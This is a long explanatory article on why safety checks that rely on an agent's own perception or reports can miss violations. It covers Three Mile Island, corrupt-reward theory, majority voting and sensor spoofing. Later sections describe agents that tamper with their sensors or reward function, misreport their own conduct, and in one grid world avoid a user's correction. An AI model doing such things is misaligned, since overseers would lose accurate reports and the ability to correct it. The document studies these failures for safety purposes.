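# Can an Agent's Own Perception Be Trusted to Report Its Safety Violations?

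## How a safety check comes to depend on what the agent perceives

An agent is any system that takes in information about its surroundings and chooses actions, such as a robot, a driverless car, or a program that operates other software. A safety check compares the agent's actions with a rule and records any violation. Often the check gets its information about events only through the agent's sensor readings, the picture its software builds from them, or a report it writes afterwards. If that information is wrong, the check can miss a violation. Engineers met this problem long before artificial intelligence, and the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, a nuclear power station in Pennsylvania, is a well-documented case.

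At four in the morning on 28 March 1979, the pumps that fed water to the steam generators of the second reactor at Three Mile Island stopped. Pressure in the reactor's cooling system rose, and a relief valve opened to lower it, as designed. The valve should have closed 13 seconds into the accident, but it stuck open. A lamp in the control room led the operators to think it had closed. The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island found in its October 1979 report that the lamp showed only that the control system had sent the signal to close, not whether the valve had closed. Cooling water drained away for 2 hours and 22 minutes. The lamp was one cause among several. The operators also throttled the emergency pumps because the water level in one tank was rising, and the Commission concluded that the core would have escaped damage, even with the valve open, if they had left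 those pumps alone.

The plant had added the lamp as a safety improvement after the valve stuck open in an incident a year earlier. The control room also had evidence that the valve was open. The drain pipe below it reached 285°F, and under one emergency procedure, 200°F indicated an open valve. But a slight leak had kept that pipe hot during normal operation, so the shift supervisor attributed the reading to leftover heat. At 4:11 an alarm signalled high water in the sump of the reactor building, another sign of a leak, but the operators still did not suspect the valve.

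The Institution of Chemical Engineers' (IChemE) *Three Mile Island Incident Summary* lists the missing position indicator among the root causes and says that a "command to close" signal "is not an adequate proxy". The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) afterwards required plants to show the position of relief and safety valves in the control room, as the NRC's *Task II.D* records. Plants could use an instrument that read the position directly or one that detected flow through the valve. The Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI) evaluated acoustic sensors for this purpose. Technicians attach them to the outside of the valve or to nearby piping, where escaping steam is much louder than the background noise around a tightly shut valve. Because such a sensor responds to the steam whatever command the control system has sent, it is an independent observer, meaning a sensor, program, person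 or institution that judges an agent's conduct without relying on the agent's own perception or report.

### From the event to the reader

The true state is how the world actually is, regardless of what the agent senses. At Three Mile Island, the true state was an open valve. An observation is the information the agent receives through its sensors or tools, which may differ from the true state. A safety violation is an event that breaks a stated safety rule, judged by the true state. A robot that hits someone has therefore committed a violation even if no sensor registered the contact, and a false alarm is not a violation.

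Several steps separate a safety violation from any person or program that might act on it. For example, a delivery robot with a rule against touching pedestrians might brush a person's arm. Its camera and bump sensor produce signals, software uses them to estimate what happened, and a check compares that estimate with the rule. The result goes into a log entry or written summary for an engineer, a regulator, or a training algorithm that adjusts the robot's behaviour.

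A safety check can go wrong in the rule that defines a violation. If the rule covers only contact, a near miss at one centimetre doesn't count as a violation. *Positive Safety Margins from Artificial Potential Field Reward Augmentation* (2026), a paper on obstacle avoidance, notes that the safety signal in training is typically a collision indicator, and that clearance around an obstacle counts only if designers build it in.

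The sensor may be dirty or out of range. It may measure a stand-in for the thing that matters, as the lamp's circuit did. Or someone may deliberately feed it a false signal, which is called spoofing.

An agent can estimate the state wrongly even when the signals it receives are accurate. An unintended difference between the true state and the agent's estimate is called a perception error. In 2023, for example, the software of a Cruise driverless car misclassified a collision with a pedestrian.

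Errors in the agent's estimate of its state carry over into any safety check that uses the estimate. Shielding, a common safeguard, blocks actions that would violate a specification, and *Positive Safety Margins from Artificial Potential Field Reward Augmentation* describes that specification as covering the observed state. The dependence is clearer in *A Control Barrier Function-Constrained Model Predictive Control Framework for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026), where the agent starts without knowing which states are safe and carries a "safety sensor" that marks nearby states as safe or unsafe at every step. An error in those marks would pass into the boundary that the agent tries to respect. Sometimes the rule is also an estimate. The method in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference* (2026) learns its safety constraint from preferences, so an agent that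 perceives the world correctly can still apply the wrong constraint.

The report may then omit a correct verdict. A log may hold only daily averages, a summary may leave out an incident, and software agents have written final reports that contradict the agents' own logs.

A correct report helps only if its reader can use it. In the early stages of the Three Mile Island accident, more than 100 alarms went off, with no way to suppress the unimportant ones. The alarm printer ran more than an hour behind and jammed at one point. Some key indicators were on the back of the control panel.

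The next step does not detect an error in the one before it. Even a flawless check can return a wrong verdict if it receives a wrong estimate, and testing the check by itself will not reveal the problem.

### Cost, and the limit on it

For agents that learn, the report of a safety violation often goes to the training process as a number. In reinforcement learning, an agent tries actions, receives a numerical reward, and adjusts its policy (its way of choosing actions) to collect more reward. Safe reinforcement learning adds a second number, the cost, which the agent receives when it breaks a safety rule. In the simplest version, found in *Safety Modulation* (2025), each violation has a cost of 1. *CRAX* (2026), a collection of test environments, has costs for hitting an obstacle, exceeding a speed limit and leaving the permitted region, and a cost that grows as the agent rises above a set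 height.

The standard framework for handling both numbers is the constrained Markov decision process. "Markov" means that what happens next depends only on the present state and action. The agent has to earn as much reward as it can while its expected total cost stays under a limit. Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs*, set out the problem in this form, simplified here to a single cost:

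$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t r(s_t,a_t)\Big] \quad\text{subject to}\quad J_c(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t c(s_t,a_t)\Big]\le d$$

Here $\pi$ is the policy, $s_t$ and $a_t$ are the state and action at step $t$, $r$ is the reward, $c$ is the cost and $d$ is the limit. The discount factor $\gamma$ gives later steps less weight, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over possible runs.

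Because the limit applies to an average, it does not rule out individual violations. *Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering* (2025) gives the example of a chemical process that must stay out of a high-temperature zone, where the constraint only keeps the expected cost low over many runs. A stricter version requires the rule to hold at every step. Kushwaha and colleagues note that this is hard to achieve by learning and that designers often enforce it with an external filter.

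A common way to solve the averaged problem is to put a price on cost. Training subtracts $\lambda$ times the cost from the reward, and keeps revising $\lambda$:

$$\lambda \leftarrow \lambda + \alpha\,(J_c(\pi)-d)$$

with $\alpha$ as the step size. When the measured cost exceeds the limit, the price rises and pushes the policy towards caution. When there is slack, the price falls and the policy has more room for risk. If the cost signal misses violations, the formula registers slack that does not exist.

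The textbook definitions leave that difficulty aside because they make $c$ a function of the state itself. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026), for instance, evaluates both reward and cost under the true dynamics. A simulator stores the true state, so it can compute the cost exactly, whatever the agent's sensors show. On a real pavement, no such record exists, and a sensor or person has to supply the cost.

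An agent may have little margin to absorb the resulting error. In *On the Robustness of Safe Reinforcement Learning under Observational Perturbations*, Liu, Guo and colleagues (2022) considered problems where some unsafe policy would earn more reward than the best safe one. They proved that, within a suitably broad class of policies, the best safe policy's expected level of safety violations then equals the limit. Any disturbance that adds violations therefore puts such an agent over the limit.

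### Error, manipulation and misreporting

Three failures can make an account of a violation false. Honest error is an unintended perception error. Outside manipulation occurs when someone falsifies the sensor data. Learned misreporting arises when training has rewarded false accounts. It can be a misreport, in which the agent makes a statement about its own conduct that contradicts its own records or omits a violation. It can also be measurement tampering, in which the agent interferes with the measurements so that they show a good outcome that did not occur.

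Liu and colleagues use the same mathematics to describe accidental error and deliberate manipulation. A function $\nu$ replaces the true state $s$ with a corrupted observation $\nu(s)$. The agent chooses its action based on $\nu(s)$, but the environment evolves from $s$. The function may represent sensor noise, a mistake in the perception software or an attacker. An agent that receives only $\nu(s)$ may be unable to tell which of these produced it.

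A report can therefore be honest but false, if it matches the agent's own estimate and that estimate is wrong. For example, a robot's sensors might miss a contact, so that its log reads "no contact". A misreport goes wrong at a later step, when the agent states something different from what it recorded.

Comparing an agent's statement with its records can expose a misreport, but after an honest error or a successful spoof the two will agree. Training the agent to be candid won't help in those cases either. Raw recordings are a partial exception, since investigators can sometimes draw a better estimate from them later. At Three Mile Island, the reactor's supplier had installed a special data recorder for the plant's start-up and never removed it. According to the President's Commission, it preserved a large amount of information that proved useful after the accident, though the NRC did not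 require plants to have one. For software agents, the nearest equivalent is the execution record, a log of the agent's actions that is kept by the surrounding system rather than written by the agent as a summary.

Training can make it hard to distinguish an accidental false reading from one the agent has learned to produce. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) describes a hypothetical house robot that discovers that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor and produces the maximum reading. The short circuit is an accident, but a learning process that favours high readings will still draw the robot back to the shower. The paper lists this case separately from that of an agent that hijacks its own reward channel, but models both with one function from true reward to observed reward. A cost sensor that fails in particular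 places would similarly draw the agent towards the places where violations go uncounted.

### An invented example: 1,000 trips

Suppose the delivery robot makes 1,000 trips, and 20 of them contain a violation, a true rate of 2%. All the figures are invented. In 5 of the 20 the cameras have a clear view, and the check catches 90% of such violations. In the other 15, the fault that caused the violation also blinds the check; low sun in the camera would do it. There the check catches 20%. With no false alarms, the expected count is

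$$5\times 0.9 + 15\times 0.2 = 4.5 + 3 = 7.5$$

so the reported rate is 0.75%, a little over a third of the true one.

Correcting for the check's accuracy in good light still leaves the estimated violation rate too low. An engineer who had measured that accuracy as 90% would divide the 7.5 counted violations by 0.9, get about 8.3, and put the rate at 0.83%. A check that caught 90% of violations in every condition would count 18 instead of 7.5. The count falls short because the shared cause concentrates violations in the conditions where the check works worst.

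Real improvements can widen the relative gap between the true and reported violation rates. If engineers eliminate the 5 clear-view violations, which are the easiest to find and study, the true rate falls by a quarter, to 1.5%, while the reported rate falls by 60%, to 0.3%.

The original count does further damage if the training formula uses it. Suppose each trip with a violation counts as 1 and the limit is an average of 0.01 per trip. The measured average is 0.0075, which is below the limit, so training lowers the penalty weight $\lambda$ even though the robot breaks the rule at twice the permitted rate.

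## Theory: when true violations can be recovered from a false signal

In the delivery robot example, a million more trips would not correct the violation count, because low sun would keep hiding the same kind of violation. Whether an agent can recover the true count depends on what it knows about how its signal goes wrong. In 2017, Everitt and colleagues proved that experience alone cannot solve this problem for reward signals, and they found a condition under which readings from other viewpoints can.

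### The corrupt reward process

An ordinary Markov decision process has one reward function. Everitt and colleagues added a second and called the result a corrupt reward Markov decision process. The true reward $\dot R(s)$ is what state $s$ is really worth by the designers' standard. The observed reward $\hat R(s)$ is the number that reaches the agent. A corruption function $C$ turns one into the other:

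$$\hat R(s) = C_s(\dot R(s))$$

The subscript in $C_s$ means the distortion can differ from state to state. In a sound state, $C_s$ leaves the true reward unchanged. In the shower that short-circuits the house robot's reward sensor, it turns every true reward into 1. All rewards lie between 0 and 1, and the number of states is finite.

Failure is measured by regret, the true reward an agent misses compared with a policy chosen with full knowledge of the world. Worst-case regret is the agent's largest regret across all the worlds it might be facing.

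A cost is a negative reward, so these results carry over to a violation signal. If each state has a cost $c(s)$ between 0 and 1, then the reward $1-c(s)$ is highest where no violation occurs, and regret is the total avoidable cost. A sensor that misses a violation makes the observed reward too high, as the shower does. An agent in safe reinforcement learning also has a task reward, but even a perfect task reward gives no information about cost unless the designers know of a link between the two.

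### Every world has a mirror image

The paper's no-free-lunch theorem applies when every true reward function and every corruption function is possible. Every policy's worst-case regret is then at least half that of the worst policy.

The proof pairs each world with a mirror image. Suppose a robot has a contact counter that reads 0 in the kitchen and 1 in the corridor. In one world the counter is right. In the mirror world the robot hits people only in the kitchen, and the counter reverses every value. The readings are identical, so the robot behaves the same way in both worlds, no matter how long it runs or how well it reasons.

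Let $M$ and $m$ be the highest and lowest average true reward that any policy can get in the original world, and let $g$ be the average that the robot's policy gets. In the mirror world every reward $r$ becomes $1-r$, so the policy gets $1-g$ and the best possible average is $1-m$. The regrets in the two worlds are

$$M-g \qquad\text{and}\qquad (1-m)-(1-g)=g-m$$

The two regrets add up to $M-m$, the worst policy's regret in the original world, so one of them must be at least $(M-m)/2$. Applying this to the world with the widest gap between $M$ and $m$ gives the theorem. In the example, a robot that spends half its time in each room has exactly half the maximum regret, and no learning algorithm can guarantee less.

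A policy with a true average cost of 0.01 in one world has a true average cost of 0.99 in the mirror world. If the cost limit is below 0.5, no policy can satisfy it in both worlds, and the robot cannot find out which world it is in.

Few real sensors reverse every reading. Everitt and colleagues call the theorem unsurprising, because if every corruption function is allowed, observed reward need not have any connection to true reward. In practice, some assumption about the corruption has to come from outside the agent's data.

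### Why suspicion is not enough

One natural assumption is that most of the signal is sound. Everitt and colleagues assumed that designers can guarantee that some states are not corrupt, and that at most $q$ of the remaining states are. They also assumed an easy environment, where the agent can reach every state, stay in any of them and find high rewards in many places.

They then considered a Bayesian agent, which assigns a probability to each possible world, updates those probabilities based on what it observes, and chooses the policy with the highest expected true reward. This agent treats the signal only as evidence, which may be corrupt. It can still do almost as badly as possible, with average regret per step approaching $1-1/n$ when as few as two of the $n$ states that carry no guarantee are corrupt.

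An agent might face six such states, with observed rewards of 1/6, 2/6 and so on up to 1. Once it has visited them all, it learns nothing from further visits, because each state always gives the same reading. It settles in the state it believes is best, say the one that reads 1. But the same six readings also occur in a world where only two states are corrupt: the state that reads 1 is truly worth 1/6, and the state that reads 1/6 is truly worth 1. In that world the agent behaves the same way and gets 1/6 per step instead of 1, a regret of 5/6. With 1,000 states, two false readings would be enough to produce a regret of 0.999.

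Distrusting the highest reading does not help. An agent whose prior makes it suspicious of a 1 will prefer a state with some other reading, and the same construction works against that state. The only exceptions are priors that leave the agent exactly undecided after it has seen everything, and almost no priors do that. This is a worst-case result, so a Bayesian agent can do well if its prior happens to fit its world. But its success then depends on that prior, because the data could never have corrected a wrong one.

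### A second viewpoint

The agent's states are self-observing, meaning it learns the reward of a state only while it is in that state. If the shower corrupts the sensor, the only evidence about the shower comes from the corrupted sensor. Everitt and colleagues proposed decoupled feedback, in which an agent in state $s$ receives a reading $\hat R_s(s')$ about a state $s'$ that may differ from $s$, or a blank if $s'$ is not observable from $s$. For instance, the house robot could ask a person in the kitchen whether standing in the shower is a good idea.

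The paper has an example with two states, here called A and B. Each has a true reward of 0 or 1, and at most one state is corrupt. To apply it to safety, let 0 stand for a violation and 1 for none. The readings show a violation at A and none at B. Four hypotheses about the true rewards are possible, and each requires certain states to be corrupt:

| True reward at A, B | Meaning | Corrupt states required if each state shows only itself | Corrupt states required if A and B each show both |
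|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 1 | Readings correct | None | None |
| 0, 0 | Missed violation at B | B | A and B |
| 1, 1 | False alarm at A | A | A and B |
| 1, 0 | Both readings wrong | A and B | A and B |

With self-observing states, the agent can rule out only the last hypothesis, because only that one requires two corrupt states. The agent could still have missed a violation at B or received a false alarm at A. With decoupled feedback, the agent gets the same pair of readings from A and from B. Every hypothesis except the first would require both A and B to be corrupt, so the agent can conclude that the readings are correct.

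The readings from the two viewpoints are conclusive only because they agree. If the reading from A showed no violation at B but the reading from B showed one, either A or B would be corrupt, and the agent could not tell which.

### The recovery condition

A third viewpoint breaks the tie. If at most one of three is corrupt, at least two give the true value, and a majority vote finds it. In general, $q$ false readings can outvote or tie with the true ones unless there are at least $q+1$ true ones, which makes $2q+1$ viewpoints in all. Everitt and colleagues proved that an agent can learn the whole true reward function if each state meets one of two conditions:

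- The agent can observe it from at least one state that is guaranteed sound.
- The agent can observe it from more than $2q$ states, where at most $q$ are corrupt.

Under these conditions, the Bayesian agent that failed before also succeeds, and its average regret falls to zero over time. The conditions are sufficient but not necessary. An agent that catches a viewpoint giving a false reading about one state can discard that viewpoint when judging other states, so it may need fewer viewpoints.

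Ordinary reinforcement learning meets the conditions only if nothing is corrupt, because the agent can observe each state only from that state itself. Learning from a supervisor's actions is a borderline case, because the actions mostly give information about states near the agent. Everitt and colleagues thought the conditions were realistic for agents that learn from stories, which can describe distant states from many places, and for agents that humans evaluate carefully in a laboratory.

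In the proof, the agent also acts at random until it has collected every reading from every state. The bound on the time this takes is finite, but it is about 21 billion steps for ten states, four actions and at most five steps on average between any two states. A better exploration method would need far fewer. The larger problems for safety are that the proof assumes the agent can return from every state, which excludes fatal accidents and wrecked robots, and that the agent may commit violations while it explores.

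### Who certifies the sound state

The paper's example of a guaranteed state is the laboratory where the designers built the agent and made it virtually certain that no corruption occurs. That certainty comes from engineering outside the model, and the agent cannot confirm it from its data.

A supervisor in a sound laboratory can reliably judge that hitting a pedestrian is a violation, but to judge a particular trip, the supervisor also needs to know whether the robot hit anyone. If that information comes from the robot's camera, a false camera report can still make the judgment wrong. The model leaves out this problem because its agent always knows which state it is in. Everitt and colleagues list a hidden or falsified state among their open questions. They also leave open what happens when the agent's actions can change the corruption, which is a problem of incentives rather than information.

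Even a trustworthy record helps only if the agent uses it properly. Nik Khah (2026), in *Easy to Catch a Liar, Hard to Clear an Honest One*, tested this on three open-weight language models with a game built like the mirror worlds. One of two buttons gives a point, and a source announces each result. After four rounds, the buttons may have swapped roles, the source may have begun reversing every result, or both, or neither. A verified record of one later round shows whether the source is reversing results, because once it starts, it never stops.

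With that record, the 72-billion-parameter Qwen model identified a lying source every time. It also called an honest source a liar in 38% of cases where nothing had changed, although it always answered correctly when the prompt stated the answer outright. The models had to reply with one letter and no written reasoning, and they are well behind current systems, so the error rates may not generalize. In a separate prompt, the two Qwen models had to choose between two new buttons. Even on histories where they had correctly identified the source as lying, they treated its report about the new buttons as true more than 80% of the time.

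### What bounds q

Agreement among the viewpoints cannot establish the bound $q$, however many agree. Everitt and colleagues point out that if every state is corrupt in a consistent way, the agent sees exactly what it would see if none were. The bound has to come from knowledge of the equipment, such as how many sensors share a power supply or how many an attacker could reach.

Some later work measures the total amount of corruption, $C$, instead of counting corrupt states. *Truly Adapting to Adversarial Constraints in Constrained MABs* (2026) studies a learner that repeatedly chooses among a few actions under constraints that may shift over time. Over $T$ rounds, its regret and its constraint violations both grow roughly as $\sqrt{T}+C$. Ignoring constants, over 10,000 rounds each is about 100 even without corruption, 150 with a corruption of 50, and 5,100 with a corruption of 5,000. The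 learner does not need to know $C$ in advance if it sees the violation that every available action would have caused, including the actions it did not take, but a robot on a pavement rarely has this information.

When the learner has to guess $C$, guessing high is safer than guessing low. In *Learning Constrained Markov Decision Processes With Non-stationary Rewards and Constraints* (2024), the error margins around each estimate are guaranteed to be valid for any guess at or above the true amount, but not for a lower one. The margins widen as the guess rises, so guessing too high leaves the learner less certain about which actions are safe.

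### When viewpoints share a fault

The majority vote tolerates viewpoints failing together, as long as no more than $q$ of them fail. Shared faults make a small $q$ hard to justify. Suppose each of three viewpoints is corrupt 10% of the time. If they fail independently, two or more are corrupt 2.8% of the time. If a single cause corrupts all three (a common-cause failure), the majority is wrong 10% of the time, no better than one viewpoint alone. The three viewpoints also agree when they are wrong, so comparing them does not reveal the error.

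Everitt and colleagues assumed that corruption depends on where the agent is, not on what it is observing. This assumption fits a sensor that short-circuits in the shower, but it fits less well when the event itself is hard to recognise. For example, a collision with a person lying on the ground might cause errors in several cameras for the same reason.

Two studies of AI judges, language models that grade the output of other models, measured how far errors overlap. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, converted the average correlation $\bar\rho$ between the errors of $n$ judges into an effective number of independent judges:

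$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(n-1)\bar\rho}$$

Ten judges with an average correlation of 0.21 were about as useful as 3.5 independent judges for estimating an average error rate. Better judges had more correlated errors. Three leading models from different companies were each right 91% to 93% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, and they all made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. Adding five weaker open-weight judges to six leading ones doubled the effective number of independent judges from 1.9 to 3.8, but the mixed panel's majority vote was slightly less accurate than that of the three leading models alone.

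A panel of nine meets the recovery condition as long as no more than four are wrong. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families decide whether one sentence follows from, contradicts or is neutral towards another, and compared their answers with the majority answer of 100 human annotators. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, while fewer than one would be expected if their errors were independent. Unanimous answers were right 90.9% of the time, compared with an expected 99.99% under independence. More elaborate ways of combining the votes recovered at most 11% of the lost accuracy. Neither study tested the detection of safety violations, and sensors of different physical kinds may share fewer errors than language models do. But both show that separate makers and high individual accuracy are poor evidence that errors are independent.

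### Recovery under other assumptions

An agent without a second viewpoint can still limit how much true reward it loses. Everitt and colleagues analysed quantilisation, in which the agent picks at random among all states whose observed reward exceeds a threshold, instead of going to the state with the highest. If 0.1% of states are corrupt and high rewards are common, its average regret is at most about 0.06. In a simulation on a grid of 25 tiles, with one corrupt tile and four good ones, Q-learning, a standard method that keeps a running estimate of each action's value, ended with an average observed reward of 0.92 and a true reward of 0.01. Quantilising agents had true rewards between 0.67 and 0.77, with wide variation between runs. With only one good tile, their true rewards fell to between 0.05 and 0.38. Random choice makes the agent less likely to settle on a false reading, but it does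 not identify which readings are false, so a violation count based on those readings would still be wrong.

*Detecting Spiky Corruption in Markov Decision Processes* (Mancuso, Kisielewski et al., 2019) shows that an agent can sometimes find the corrupt states from its ordinary readings. The method assumes that true reward changes smoothly between neighbouring states, while corrupt readings stand out as spikes. Its algorithm marks the readings that differ too sharply from the rest. In two small grid worlds, an agent trained on the corrupted signal earned a true reward of 48, while one using the algorithm earned the optimal 64. The agent using the algorithm needed about twice as many episodes as an agent with clean rewards. The designers have to supply a measure of distance between states that fits the true reward. This is awkward for safety, because a real violation can also look like a spike.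 A robot one centimetre from a pedestrian has a cost of 0, and a robot in contact has a cost of 1.

The shower gives a false reading on every visit, so averaging many visits does not help. Other work studies intermittent corruption, where only a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the readings is false and most visits give good information. *Robust Q-Learning under Corrupted Rewards* (2024) reports that ordinary Q-learning can still end up arbitrarily far from the right values, and describes a robust version whose remaining error is of order $\sqrt{\varepsilon}$. *Corruption-Tolerant Asynchronous Q-Learning with Near-Optimal Rates* (2025) proves that some error of this order is unavoidable when rewards are noisy. Its proof uses two worlds that a learner cannot tell apart, much like the mirror images. The assumption that most readings are correct does not fit the delivery robot's check well, since the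 check misses 80% of violations in low sun.

Missing readings are easier to handle than false ones. In *Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes*, Kazemipour, Parisi and colleagues (2025) studied an agent whose rewards pass through a monitor that shows either the true value or nothing. Their algorithm first tries to observe every reward it can, then assumes the worst about the rest. In a safety setting, the agent would treat an unobserved place as a violation and avoid it. They proved that the agent approaches the best policy for that worst case even if some rewards never become visible. The result depends on the monitor never showing a false value. A camera blinded by the sun breaks that assumption if it reports "no contact", but would satisfy it if it detected the glare and returned no reading.

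Learning is sometimes possible even when most of the data is false. *Learning from Untrusted Data* (Charikar, Steinhardt and Valiant, 2016) considers a dataset in which only a fraction $\alpha$ of the points is genuine and the rest may be anything. If $\alpha$ is one half, the false points can be an exact copy of the genuine ones shifted to another place, and no method can tell which is which. But an algorithm can often produce a short list of answers that includes an accurate one. That answer can then be identified with a small set of verified points, whose required number grows only with the logarithm of the list's length. A few carefully checked trips could therefore make up for the lack of a genuine majority, provided that the genuine data follow a reasonably regular pattern and someone can vouch for the checks.

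Control engineers have studied a case that the corrupt reward process leaves out, in which the readings of the state itself are false. *Safety of Linear Systems under Severe Sensor Attacks* (Tan, Ong and colleagues, 2024) considers systems that follow known linear equations, where an attacker can set the readings of $s$ sensors to any value. The true state can be recovered with certainty if and only if the remaining measurements would still determine it after any $2s$ sensors were removed. If each sensor measures a robot's position directly and one may be false, recovery again requires three sensors.

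With only two instruments, readings of 0 and 5 metres leave two plausible positions. Tan and colleagues showed that a robot can sometimes still be controlled safely. Their safety filter allows only commands that meet the safety condition at every plausible position, so it doesn't need to identify the true position. No such command may exist if the plausible positions require opposite manoeuvres. *Secure Safety Filter Design for Sampled-data Nonlinear Systems under Sensor Spoofing Attacks* (2025) extends the approach to nonlinear systems.

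Safety fails abruptly as the number of false sensors rises. *Runtime Assurance Under Measurement Attack* (2026), on learned controllers for mobile phone networks, describes a guarantee that "fails discontinuously" under conditions that would only make a state estimate less accurate. With three position instruments, one false reading leaves the robot's estimate exact. If two false readings agree, they outvote the true one, and the robot acts on a wrong position with no sign that anything has changed.

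## Theory: when an agent gains by misleading its observer

In the corrupt reward process, the faults have fixed locations, and an agent can only walk into them. The problem is harder when the agent's own actions can cause the fault. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of an office-cleaning robot that earns reward for not seeing any messes. Its designers want a clean floor, but they reward what the robot sees because it can check the floor only through its camera. The robot might therefore close the camera's shutter, which earns the same reward as cleaning the floor and takes less work.

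Amodei and colleagues point out that limiting the maximum reward removes the incentive for freak strategies with enormous payoffs, but doesn't stop a robot from closing its eyes to get the ordinary full score. In principle, designers can always find a reward based on the robot's actions and observations that is equivalent to the real objective. But that reward would have to depend on details like when the robot last looked at each part of the floor, which usually makes it too complicated to use.

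A heavier penalty can also fail. Suppose a delivery robot loses $\lambda$ points for each contact its bump sensor registers, and it registers 4 a week (the figures are invented). Driving slowly would prevent 3 of them but reduce the delivery reward by 2 points, a net gain of $3\lambda-2$. Letting mud build up on the sensor would hide all 4 without reducing the delivery reward, a gain of $4\lambda$. The robot scores higher with the muddy sensor at every value of $\lambda$, and the advantage, $\lambda+2$, grows with the penalty.

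### The delusion box

Ring and Orseau (2011), in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, studied a general version of the problem using a "delusion box", which is any mechanism that lets an agent rewrite its observations before they reach it. They asked which idealised agents would use one, assuming the agents plan perfectly and have explored enough to suspect that the box exists.

An agent that maximises reward can set the box to show the top reward of 1 at every step. Let $P$ be the probability it assigns to the box existing, and $\bar r$ the average reward it expects if the box exists but it leaves the box alone. Using the box is worth more than $P$. Not using it is worth less than $P\bar r + (1-P)$, which generously assumes full reward in any world without a box. The agent will therefore use the box no later than when

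$$P > \frac{1}{2-\bar r}$$

If honest work earns 0.5 on average, the agent uses the box by the time it is 67% sure that the box exists, or 91% sure if honest work earns 0.9.

A goal-seeking agent, whose goal is defined in terms of observations, feeds itself the observations that count as success. A prediction-seeking agent, which is rewarded for correctly predicting its next input, replaces its real inputs with a predictable sequence. But a knowledge-seeking agent, which tries to rule out as many hypotheses about its environment as it can, gains no lasting benefit from replacing its inputs, because inputs it wrote itself teach it nothing about the outside world.

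The reward-maximising agent can falsify the reward and leave the rest of each observation intact, so it may still have accurate information about the world even though its reward no longer reflects that world.

Ring and Orseau call their results "statements" and "arguments" rather than theorems, and Bill Hibbard's *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) notes that the arguments are not complete proofs. The results also concern agents that choose every action to maximise a fixed quantity, and researchers disagree about whether training produces such agents.

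### Drawing the incentive

A causal influence diagram shows where an incentive to tamper could arise. Squares represent the agent's decisions, diamonds the rewards it maximises, and circles everything else. An arrow into a decision shows what information the agent has when it decides, and any other arrow means that one thing can affect another. An agent can gain by changing something only if that thing lies on a path of arrows from one of its decisions to a reward.

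Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2021), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, drew such a diagram for an agent whose reward depends on an observation. Applied to the cleaning robot, it contains two paths from the action $A_1$ to the reward $R_2$:

$$A_1 \to S_2 \to O_2 \to R_2$$

$$A_1 \to \Theta^{O}_2 \to O_2 \to R_2$$

Here $S_2$ is the state of the floor, $O_2$ is the picture, and $\Theta^{O}_2$ is the condition of the camera, which determines how the picture relates to the floor. The designers intended the first path, in which the robot cleans the floor and the picture improves. The second path exists because the robot can also change the camera. If the reward depended directly on the floor, the robot would gain nothing by blocking the camera.

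If a robot steers using the same camera that determines its reward, it has a reason not to cover that camera, because it needs the picture to choose its next action. If a separate ceiling camera determines the reward, the robot can cover it without losing any information. Everitt and colleagues conclude that the net incentive to tamper is stronger when the agent and the reward function use different observations. This is a drawback of separate sensors, even though they can reveal faults that the agent's own sensors miss.

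The absence of a path proves that the incentive is absent, but a path shows only that the incentive is possible, because an arrow means that one variable may affect another. An early version of the path rule appeared in *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams. Part I* (2019). *Incentives for Responsiveness, Instrumental Control and Impact* (Carey, Langlois and colleagues, 2020) argued that the definitions in that work overstate the incentives that shape behaviour. Under those definitions, a pilot would have an incentive to observe the plane's altitude even if the altitude sensors were broken beyond repair. *Agent Incentives* (2021) introduced narrower definitions, but these still do not measure the strength of an incentive, and they require the analyst to know the causal structure.

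### Tampering with the reward function

An agent can tamper with its reward function, the program that turns information into a score, for example by replacing it with one that always returns the maximum. It can also tamper with the information the program receives, as when a car exploits a bug in its GPS receiver to appear to have arrived. Engineers can test the program on any input they like, but they cannot as easily test how the input relates to every possible state of the world.

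Everitt and colleagues compared remedies for function tampering in a small grid world where the user wants diamonds brought to a goal area. The initial reward function wrongly pays for rocks and penalises diamonds. A visit to the user corrects it, but the agent can also rewrite it by stepping on certain tiles. The best policy for each kind of agent is:

| Agent | How it scores a plan | What it does |
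|---|---|---|
| Standard | By the reward it will observe | Rewrites the function to pay for both, then collects rocks and diamonds |
| Current function, allowing for later changes | By today's function, expecting its later actions to follow later functions | Avoids the user and collects rocks |
| Current function, ignoring later changes | By today's function, as if it would guide all later actions | Leaves the tiles alone, does not avoid the user, and collects diamonds |
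| Direct learner | By its best estimate of what the user intends | Visits the user, then collects diamonds |
| Counterfactual learner | By the function the user would have set if the agent had followed a fixed, safe policy | Predicts that function and collects diamonds |

The two designs that use the current function assume that the function scores only the state of the world and that nothing outside the agent reacts to it. If other agents could inspect the function, for instance, the agent might gain by changing it to look cooperative. The design that allows for later changes also requires that the function carry no information about future events. Even then, an agent with this design has a reason to resist correction, as its behaviour in the grid world shows.

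The direct learner treats the user's corrections as evidence, so it depends on its prior beliefs about what the user might intend and how corrections relate to those intentions. It cannot learn that relation from experience, because it never observes the intended reward. The no-free-lunch theorem also relies on the intended reward being unobserved. The counterfactual learner avoids this problem, but it must predict what the user would have done if the agent had acted differently. Both learners still have an incentive to learn more about the user's wishes, possibly by interrogating the user by force.

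### Tampering with the input

In a second grid world, the agent can add fake diamonds to its view, as if taping small pictures to its camera lens. One remedy is to base the reward on the whole history of actions and observations, which includes the trip to fetch the pictures. If some fixed policy reliably completes the task, rewarding the agent only for following that policy rules out tampering. But designers who could write such a reward could usually program the policy directly.

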